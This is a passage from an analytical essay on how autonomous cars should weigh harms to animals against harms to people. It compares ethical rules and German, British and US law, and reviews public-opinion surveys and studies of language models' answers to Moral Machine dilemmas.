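Ryder allows some trade-offs between individuals. Causing someone slight and brief pain may be justified if it prevents severe pain in someone else, so in Case A the car may brake for the cat. But he holds that it is never justified to cause severe pain without consent, a rule he admits is "arbitrary but axiomatic". This rule doesn't settle Case B if the dog would suffer badly, because driving on hurts the dog, leaving the road may hurt the passenger, and neither has consented. The car should stay on the road if it compares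 the worst that could happen to each, because the passenger can suffer more than the dog, but it should leave the road if it multiplies pain by probability.

Painism also makes the answer in Case C depend on how long a crab takes to die. Ryder measures pain roughly as intensity times duration, and he counts boredom as pain. Suppose the worst human pain has an intensity of 1 and the worst a crab can feel is 0.06. A crab that dies in ten seconds suffers 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 units. A passenger who is slightly bored for an hour, at an intensity of 0.001, suffers 0.001 × 3,600 = 3.6 units. The car should then drive over the crabs, whether there are 300 or three million. If one crab would take an hour to die, it would suffer 216 units and the car should wait.

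The argument about totals is not very convincing either. If two people have toothache, nobody has a double toothache, but a second person is still in pain, which seems a good enough reason to think that two toothaches are worse than one. Ryder accepts that killing fewer people isn't necessarily better than killing many. So if a car had to hit either one cyclist or five, with the same injuries to each, the cyclists' own pain would give it no reason to prefer hitting the one, a result few cyclists would accept.

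### Adding up only comparable claims

Limited aggregation is a compromise between adding up all claims and adding up none. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Most of us think that we should rescue him however many viewers there are, but also that we should save five lives rather than one. Limited aggregation explains both judgments by adding up claims only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

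A designer would have to decide how strong a claim must be to count. Suppose she ignores any claim less than 5 per cent as strong as the strongest opposing one. In Case C, the passenger with chest pains faces a 10 per cent chance of death, so her claim is 0.1. Each crab's claim is 0.003, or 3 per cent of hers, which is below the threshold. The car therefore drives on, even if there are a million crabs. If the passenger is only going to her hotel, the crabs' claims are far stronger than hers, and the car waits.

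Limited aggregation stops small harms from outweighing a life, so it also prevents the ants' combined claims from outweighing the neighbour's. It doesn't justify the summer drive, though, if an insect's death has a weight of 0.000025. An hour of the passenger's time is worth only 0.0000015 of a human death, so a single insect's claim would be stronger than hers. The rule therefore doesn't stop the claims of small creatures, whose weights are uncertain, from outweighing human convenience. Nor does it change Case B, where the dog's claim is stronger after allowing for probability.

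The threshold looks arbitrary. If the designer chose a fiftieth instead of a twentieth, the crabs' claims would count and add up to 0.9, so the car would make the passenger wait. It is hard to believe that whether someone gets to a hospital should depend on such a choice. A defender can reply that the voting age is arbitrary too and we still need one. That is a fair defence of the threshold as a practical rule, but it doesn't show that the threshold marks a real moral difference.

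A second difficulty, which matters more to engineers, is that the threshold can make the ranking of paths circular. With the threshold still at a fiftieth, suppose a car has three possible paths, which would certainly kill one person, 11 dogs or 400 crabs. Each dog's death counts for 0.1 of a person's, so the dogs together outweigh the person. Each crab's death counts for 0.003, which is more than a fiftieth of a dog's, so the crabs' deaths can be added up against the dogs' and outweigh them. But 0.003 is less than a fiftieth of a person's, so the crabs' deaths don't count against the person's, and the person outweighs the crabs. Whichever path the car takes, another is better. A planner that picks the path with the lowest score can't represent this ranking, because scores can't produce a circular order.

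### Putting humans first

Lexical priority is a ranking in which no amount of the lower good outweighs any amount of the higher, just as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. If human safety has lexical priority over animal safety, no number of ants outweighs the neighbour, the passenger with chest pains goes to the hospital, and the car in Case B stays on the road. Some legal rules also put humans first, and this is by far the easiest of the alternatives to explain to a buyer.

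Applied strictly, the ranking forbids braking hard for the cat in Case A, because doing so slightly raises the chance of a minor injury to the van's driver. Under the ranking, even that small increase outweighs a cat's life, or a thousand cats' lives. In practice, animals would almost never affect what the car did, because they would matter only when two paths carried exactly the same risk to people, which is rare.

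It also matters which human interests have priority. If only safety does, the car can wait an hour for the crabs to cross. If comfort and time also have priority, it should drive over them to get the passenger to her hotel sooner.

The ranking also needs a justification, and species and intelligence are no easier to defend as reasons for ranking than as tests of who counts. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that a future machine with greater capacities than ours could claim the same priority over us. They find it "suspiciously self-serving" to say that humans are just above the only threshold that matters.

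A better justification is based on relationships. Sebo, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe his view, thinks that we may give some priority to those with whom we have social bonds. A carmaker has such a relationship with its passengers, who have trusted it with their lives, and arguably with the people who share the road with its cars. This gives the carmaker a reason to refuse to put these people at large risk for the sake of animals, but not to ignore a dog whenever there is the slightest chance of someone getting a bruise.

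The natural fix is to limit how much risk the car may add to people for an animal's sake. The car weighs animals by the scoring rule unless the added risk exceeds the limit, in which case it puts people first. Suppose the limit is 0.0001 expected deaths in any one emergency. Braking for the cat adds 0.000057, so the car brakes. Leaving the road for the dog adds 0.01, so the car stays on the road. Making the passenger with chest pains wait adds 0.1, so the car drives her to the hospital.

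This limit is as arbitrary as the threshold in limited aggregation. If hard braking also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the van's driver, the risk would exceed the limit and the car would hit the cat. A limit on each emergency also doesn't account for how often emergencies happen. A million such stops across a fleet would save about 700,000 cats but cause about 19,000 minor injuries, equal to 57 deaths on the severity scale. A company should therefore set a limit for the whole fleet as well.

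### What speed limits already trade

Utilitarians can reply that we weigh small benefits against deaths all the time, including whenever we set a speed limit. If a life is valued at $13.2 million and an hour at $20, one death is equivalent to 660,000 hours, or one minute on each of about 40 million trips. A government that raises a limit on that basis has decided that enough saved minutes outweigh a person's life. No traveler's claim to a saved minute is remotely as strong as the claim of the person who will die, so Regan's comparison and limited aggregation both seem to forbid raising the limit and, applied consistently, might forbid driving.

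People who object to adding up benefits and harms across different people have a good answer when a small road risk falls on humans. Before setting out, each traveller could be offered a saving of one minute in exchange for a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, and most would accept. Each would be weighing a benefit and a risk within their own life, as with having a tooth pulled, so no adding across people is needed. This answer works less well for a child who never travels by car but has to cross the road.

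The argument that drivers may impose risks on each other because everyone benefits doesn't work at all for animals. A hedgehog bears the risk of faster traffic and saves no time. Critics of utilitarianism therefore need some other account of why we may drive past a wood at night. Utilitarians have one, since they can compare the hedgehogs' risk with the drivers' time. In Case E, the result was that the car should slow down.

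Case B also changes across a whole fleet. If cars leave the road in a hundred such emergencies, about one passenger will die and 80 dogs will live. Someone who rejects adding can compare that passenger's death with each dog's death separately and conclude that the car should stay on the road. But the same reasoning would forbid braking for the cat if braking carried even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death, because about 100 drivers would die in a million stops. At this scale, refusing to add comes very close to giving humans strict priority.

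### How far the objection succeeds

The table shows the result of each rule in a single emergency, with every claim multiplied by its probability. It leaves out Korsgaard's view, which yields no figures, and painism, whose results depend on how slowly the victims die.

| Rule | A: cat | B: dog | C: going to the hotel | C: chest pains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Brake | Leave the road | Wait | Wait |
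| Regan's rights | Brake | Leave the road | Wait | Drive on |
| Limited aggregation, threshold of a twentieth | Brake | Leave the road | Wait | Drive on |
| Strict priority for human safety | Don't brake | Stay on the road | Wait | Drive on |
| Simple sum with a limit on human risk | Brake | Stay on the road | Wait | Drive on |

The objection shows that a car should not use the simple sum as its only rule. It is wrong to make someone with chest pains wait for crabs, and giving each crab less weight only raises the number of crabs needed to justify the wait. But the objection does not refute the capacity to suffer as a test of who counts, because every rule in the table except strict priority gives the cat real protection, and none of them requires a different test.

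Some of the results that critics dislike have sources other than adding up suffering. Case B comes from multiplying a harm by its probability, and Cooper's example of the bullies comes from letting a machine judge people's characters. Even a utilitarian might agree to keep information about character from the car. Sebo points out that utilitarians can rarely estimate consequences reliably, and that following rules and respecting rights is likely to do a lot of good in the long run. For these reasons, a utilitarian could also accept a limit on the risk that cars impose on people to protect animals.

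Most people would probably give the answers in the last row, partly because the limit of one ten-thousandth was chosen to produce them. A carmaker would have to defend its own limit, which would decide more cases than the exact moral weight of a dog. Insects need separate treatment, because a limit on human risk doesn't settle whether a summer drive is worth the deaths of 1,000 of them. As long as estimates of their moral weight differ by a factor of 12,000, it is sensible to leave them out of the car's emergency decisions and look for easy ways to kill fewer, such as avoiding roads beside wetlands on evenings when insects swarm.

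## Checking the rule against law and public opinion

The law may already determine how much risk to people a carmaker can accept for an animal's sake. Germany has the most explicit rules. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the country's transport minister, published 20. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of the motoring club ADAC, but nobody representing an animal welfare organisation.

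Rule 7 covers dangerous situations that a car can't escape. It gives priority to protecting human life and requires programmers to make the car "accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this can prevent injury to a person. The rule places both animals and property below people, but it doesn't rank animals against property. A designer can therefore make the car hit a fence to spare a dog, as long as nobody gets hurt.

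Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between possible victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids designers "to offset victims against one another", though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These two provisions are hard to reconcile. If a car must hit either one cyclist or five, a program that minimises injuries will hit the one, which looks very much like offsetting. Rule 9 adds that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice others who had no part in creating them.

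Under rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission thought such a choice depends too much on the situation, including how the people involved behave. Rule 5 is more useful for animals, although it doesn't mention them. It calls for cars that drive defensively and look ahead, so that dilemmas don't arise.

### What the 2021 law made binding

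The ministry announced in August 2017 that it would implement the guidelines (Engadget, *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech*, 2017). Germany passed its law on autonomous driving four years later. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes the law as the first national framework for level 4 vehicles, which can drive without human supervision under set conditions. Lütge had been a member of the commission.

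The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system with three features:

- It must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
- If the car can't avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, and human life has "die höchste Priorität", the highest priority.
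- If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weight them by personal features.

Parliament amended other parts of the bill but kept these requirements. In its notes on the bill, the government cites rule 7 and the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life. It also explains that lawmakers could never list every possible dilemma, so a general rule was more suitable.

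Unlike the commission, the law doesn't mention animals or ban offsetting victims. This may be why Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of the law's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. A designer will not find a clear answer in the law on whether the car should hit one cyclist or five.

The law does not mention animals, but their welfare is arguably still one of the interests whose importance the system has to consider. Since 2002 the German constitution has made animal protection an aim of the state, and the Animal Welfare Act forbids anyone to cause an animal pain, suffering or harm without reasonable cause. On that reading, German law allows, and possibly requires, a designer to give a dog some weight for its own sake, but never enough to put its life above a person's.

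A separate ordinance contains the technical details. The version that Verkehrslexikon reproduces, which includes amendments from May 2026, gives the highest priority to the safety of road users, uninvolved third parties and passengers. The car must avoid colliding with road users and third parties if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone. When one life or another is at risk, it may not treat people outside the car as less important than its passengers.

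The ordinance also normally limits shuttle buses with standing or unbelted passengers to braking at 2.4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, not counting reaction time, compared with about 6 metres at 6 metres per second squared. The ordinance allows harder braking depending on the danger to passengers, other road users and third parties. It doesn't list danger to an animal as a reason, so a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h may well hit a dog 10 metres ahead. At 20 km/h, it could stop in about 6 metres with the same gentle braking.

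### The five cases under German rules

The next table applies these rules to the earlier cases. The middle columns give the results of adding up all harms, with and without the limit of 0.0001 expected human deaths per emergency. In Case D, the robot has a 2 per cent chance of being sentient.

| Case | Simple sum | Sum with a limit | German rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake hard for a cat | Brake | Brake | Disputed |
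| B: leave the road for a dog | Leave the road | Stay on the road | Stay on the road |
| C: wait for crabs, going to the hotel | Wait | Wait | Waiting allowed |
| C: wait for crabs, chest pains | Wait | Drive on | Not clearly covered |
| D: leave the road for a robot | Leave the road | Stay on the road | Stay on the road |
| E: slow down at night | Slow down | Slow down | Slowing down allowed |

The clearest breach is in Case B, where a car following the simple sum would take a 1 in 100 chance of killing its passenger to save a dog. This conflicts with rule 7, the law's priority for human life and the ordinance's limits on swerving. Swerving for the robot conflicts with them too, because a robot is property under German law, however likely it is to feel pain.

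Case A is harder to judge. Rule 7 protects people from injury of any kind, so on a strict reading the car should hit the cat if hard braking might bruise the van's driver. The law gives the highest priority only to human *life*, which leaves room to weigh a small chance of a bruise against a cat's death. Both texts are also written as if the outcome of each choice were certain, so neither settles whether a 2 per cent chance of a minor injury counts as a conflict.

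An ordinary traffic rule may decide the matter. Self-driving cars in Germany must comply with traffic regulations on their own, according to the Library of Congress (2021) summary of the act. One regulation forbids braking hard without a compelling reason when another vehicle is following. German courts have disagreed about whether a small animal is a compelling reason, so a designer can't assume that the cat is one.

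The accident rules don't cover the passenger with chest pains, because she is harmed by a delay, not a collision. But it would be odd to put human life first in a crash and then let a passenger die while the car waits for crabs. Driving slowly past a wood at night is easier to defend and fits rule 5, as long as the car doesn't hold up traffic without good reason.

The weights for humans raise a separate legal problem. A rule that weighted each person by their own capacity to suffer would breach the ban on weighting by personal features. A rule that counted lost years of life would also breach it, because it would favour the young. So would the version of David Cooper's car that drives into the bullies. A rule that gives every human a weight of 1 and every human death the same fixed figure complies with the ban.

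A limit on human risk brings the rule closer to German law, but the rule may still not fully comply. A limit of 0.0001 allows a car to add a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone to save an animal. A strict court could find that this fails to give human life the highest priority. The carmaker could answer that every journey involves some risk to people, and that the law can't require a car to ignore animals whenever avoiding them adds any risk to people. Until a court rules, a cautious carmaker would set a lower limit in Germany.

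### The British standard and the missing cat

Britain has no comparable ranking. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles. The principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026.

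This standard doesn't mention animals, but it could protect some of them indirectly. A careful driver would have waited for the woman who was trying to coax KitKat out, so a car that drove off would fail the standard because of how it treated her. The standard gives a fox in the dark much less protection, because it accepts the excuse, which Singer and Tse reject, that no human would have seen the animal in time.

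British law on reporting collisions is older and names particular species. Under section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver must stop after an accident that injures a horse, cattle, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog outside the vehicle. The driver must also give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking, or else report the accident to the police within 24 hours. The list leaves out cats and all wild animals, including foxes, deer and hedgehogs.

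The capacity to suffer can't explain that list. A cat with a broken pelvis has as strong a claim as a dog with the same injury, and a much stronger one than a dog with a scratch. The list seems to reflect which animals were valuable to farmers and other owners. In January 2023, Members of Parliament debated a petition to add cats, but the government declined to change the law. Since June 2024, owners in England have had to microchip their cats, which makes the owners easier to trace.

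If a designer copied the legal list into the software, the car would stop after hitting a goat but not a cat. Section 170 does not prevent a company from doing better, for instance by having the car report every probable collision with an animal to a control room, where staff could call a vet.

### Reporting in the United States and Germany

No federal law in the United States sets out how a self-driving car should weigh animals against people, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes. Since June 2025, its order has set a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for many less serious crashes of automated vehicles. The crash data include animals as a category, which is how the public knows about Waymo's collisions with them. But the duty to report depends on harm to people or property, so a company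 need not report hitting a squirrel if no person is hurt and nothing is damaged.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies that test driverless cars to report collisions involving property damage, injury or death within ten days. California treats pets as property, so an injured dog with an owner falls under the rule much more clearly than an injured raccoon. Lawmakers can easily include cats, as they have in New York, where a driver who injures a horse, dog, cat or farm animal classed as cattle must stop and try to find the owner or an officer, but the New York rule doesn't cover wild animals.

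After KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission District on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution in November 2025. It called on the state to let voters in each county decide whether driverless cars could operate there, but it would not have required the cars to detect cats. A narrower demand, such as that companies publish what their cars sensed before each collision with an animal, would have been more useful for preventing further collisions.

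German law requires companies to record more. The Bundestag bill requires the car's keeper to store data after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The 13 kinds of data include the car's position, speed and acceleration, the state of its safety systems and the weather, but not how the car classified the object in front of it. An investigator could therefore find out that the car had not braked for a duck, but not whether the software had detected a duck, a plastic bag or nothing. The ordinance allows only the licensing authorities to use the stored data, so the public would not find out either.

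### The Moral Machine

The largest study of public opinion on these choices is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues. They built a website where anyone could judge what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each visitor normally saw 13 scenes, each with two possible outcomes. For example, the car might stay on course and kill three pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill a dog and two cats inside. The researchers varied nine factors, including species, number, age, gender, social status and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

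Sparing humans over pets was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing more lives and sparing the young. Participants' probability of sparing the humans was about 0.6 higher than their probability of sparing the pets. If a scene has only humans on one side and only pets on the other, the two probabilities add up to 1, so they are roughly 0.8 for the humans and 0.2 for the pets.

About one decision in five therefore spared the animals and let people die. This may be partly because the pedestrians in some scenes were breaking the law, or because some visitors were treating the exercise as a game. Still, public support for strict human priority doesn't seem to be unanimous.

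Awad and colleagues also ranked individual characters by how often participants spared them. Babies in pushchairs and children ranked highest. Dogs ranked near the bottom, followed by criminals and then cats. Dogs and cats can probably suffer about equally, so the gap between them is hard to justify morally. Ranking criminals below dogs reflects a judgment about what criminals deserve rather than how much they can suffer, and German law would forbid a car to use that judgment.

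Preferences differed between countries, which the researchers sorted into three clusters. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which contains many Latin American countries, France, and some places with French influence. If carmakers programmed cars to follow local opinion directly, dogs with the same capacity to suffer would get more protection in some countries than in others.

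The sample isn't representative of those countries either. Participants chose to visit the site, and many were college-educated young men. The large number of decisions makes the averages very precise, but it doesn't correct for the absence of people who never took part.

The scenes also forced people to choose. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, added the option of having the car treat people equally, and most participants preferred this to favouring anyone by features such as age or gender. Because the preferences for some people over others largely disappeared when participants had this third option, they are poor evidence for how to program a car.

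### How children and adults weigh animals

In two studies, *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom, 2021) asked 622 participants, either adults or children aged 5 to 9, who should be saved when different numbers of humans and animals were in danger. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. They valued pigs less, but most still chose ten pigs over one human. Most adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs.

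The researchers suggest that people learn the common view that humans are far more important than animals, and that they learn it fairly late. This counts against the idea that everyone simply sees that humans come first. It doesn't show that the view is mistaken, since children also learn late that they should keep promises to people they dislike. The children's preference for dogs over pigs suggests that familiarity already influences them, because pigs are probably at least as able to suffer as dogs.

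Adults become less consistent when the animal is their own. Topolski, Weaver, Martin and McCoy (2013), in *Choosing Between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people whom they would save from a runaway bus. About 40 per cent would save their own pet over a foreign tourist, but hardly anyone would save it over a close relative. Loyalty may explain why an owner hesitates, but it is not a reason to program a car to do the same, because the car has no such loyalty. If a manufacturer let owners choose how much priority the car gives their own dog, tourists would bear a risk because of someone else's affection for a pet.

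### The same dilemmas on language models

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2024) presented these dilemmas as text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and asked them to choose between two outcomes. The models' choices broadly matched human preferences for sparing people over pets and for sparing more lives, but the models' preferences were often more extreme than people's.

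A later study by Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), *Large-Scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, covered 52 models. The proprietary models and the larger open ones came fairly close to human judgments, but newer versions weren't consistently closer than older ones. Model makers have since replaced many of those versions, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model would choose.

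*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) covers more than pets on a road. When asked to choose directly, language models were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. But the models showed no preference for humans when the researchers described the human and the animal as having equal mental capacities, and they tended to save the animal if its capacities were greater. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models weigh cognitive capacity more than species.

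That would be a poor basis for a driving rule, because it makes reason the test of moral standing again and, if applied to humans, would break the German ban on weighting people by personal features. A company that builds a language model into its driving software should therefore test how the model ranks both people and animals.

Agreement between language models and people doesn't provide independent support for the views of either, because the models were trained on human writing, including a great deal of discussion of the Moral Machine. If a model's answers favor humans over cats, that mostly reflects the preferences of the people who wrote its training data.

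### What public opinion can settle

Public support doesn't make a rule right. Most people once accepted the treatment of enslaved people that Bentham condemned, and most would have rejected the argument in his footnote. Surveys are particularly weak evidence about animals, because no animal takes part and many participants benefit from practices that harm animals. If a survey finds that the public ranks cats below dogs, a designer can learn about people's attitudes from it, but not how much a cat suffers when it is run over.

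These experiments also concern choices between certain deaths, which are rare. Roff made the same complaint about the trolley problem. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving noted in 2017 that no technology had enough information to assess the impact of an accident reliably. Someone who would kill a dog to save a person might or might not accept the small risk to the van's driver in Case A.

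Public acceptance still matters, because a safer car saves nobody if people refuse to use it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of others. But they preferred to ride in cars that always protected their passengers, and they were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required the sacrifice. The researchers warned that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying safer technology.

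The same could happen with animals. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 human deaths a year, and a rule that risks passengers' lives for dogs delays the fleet by a month. About 83 more people would die. If a dog's death has a weight of 0.1, the rule would have to save more than 830 extra dogs to make up for the delay. So even someone who thinks the swerve in Case B is right has a reason not to program it.

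Ignoring animals can also reduce public trust. After KitKat's death, people complained that the car had not waited, which would have put nobody at risk. A carmaker may therefore have more room to protect animals in ways like this than the forced choices suggest.

Researchers could improve these surveys by asking about those measures. They could ask passengers whether they would accept the five extra minutes in Case E, how many animals the delay would have to save, and what chance of a minor injury they would accept to spare a cat. The answers still couldn't set an animal's moral weight, but they would help a company find out how much protection it can offer before its customers switch to a less careful car.
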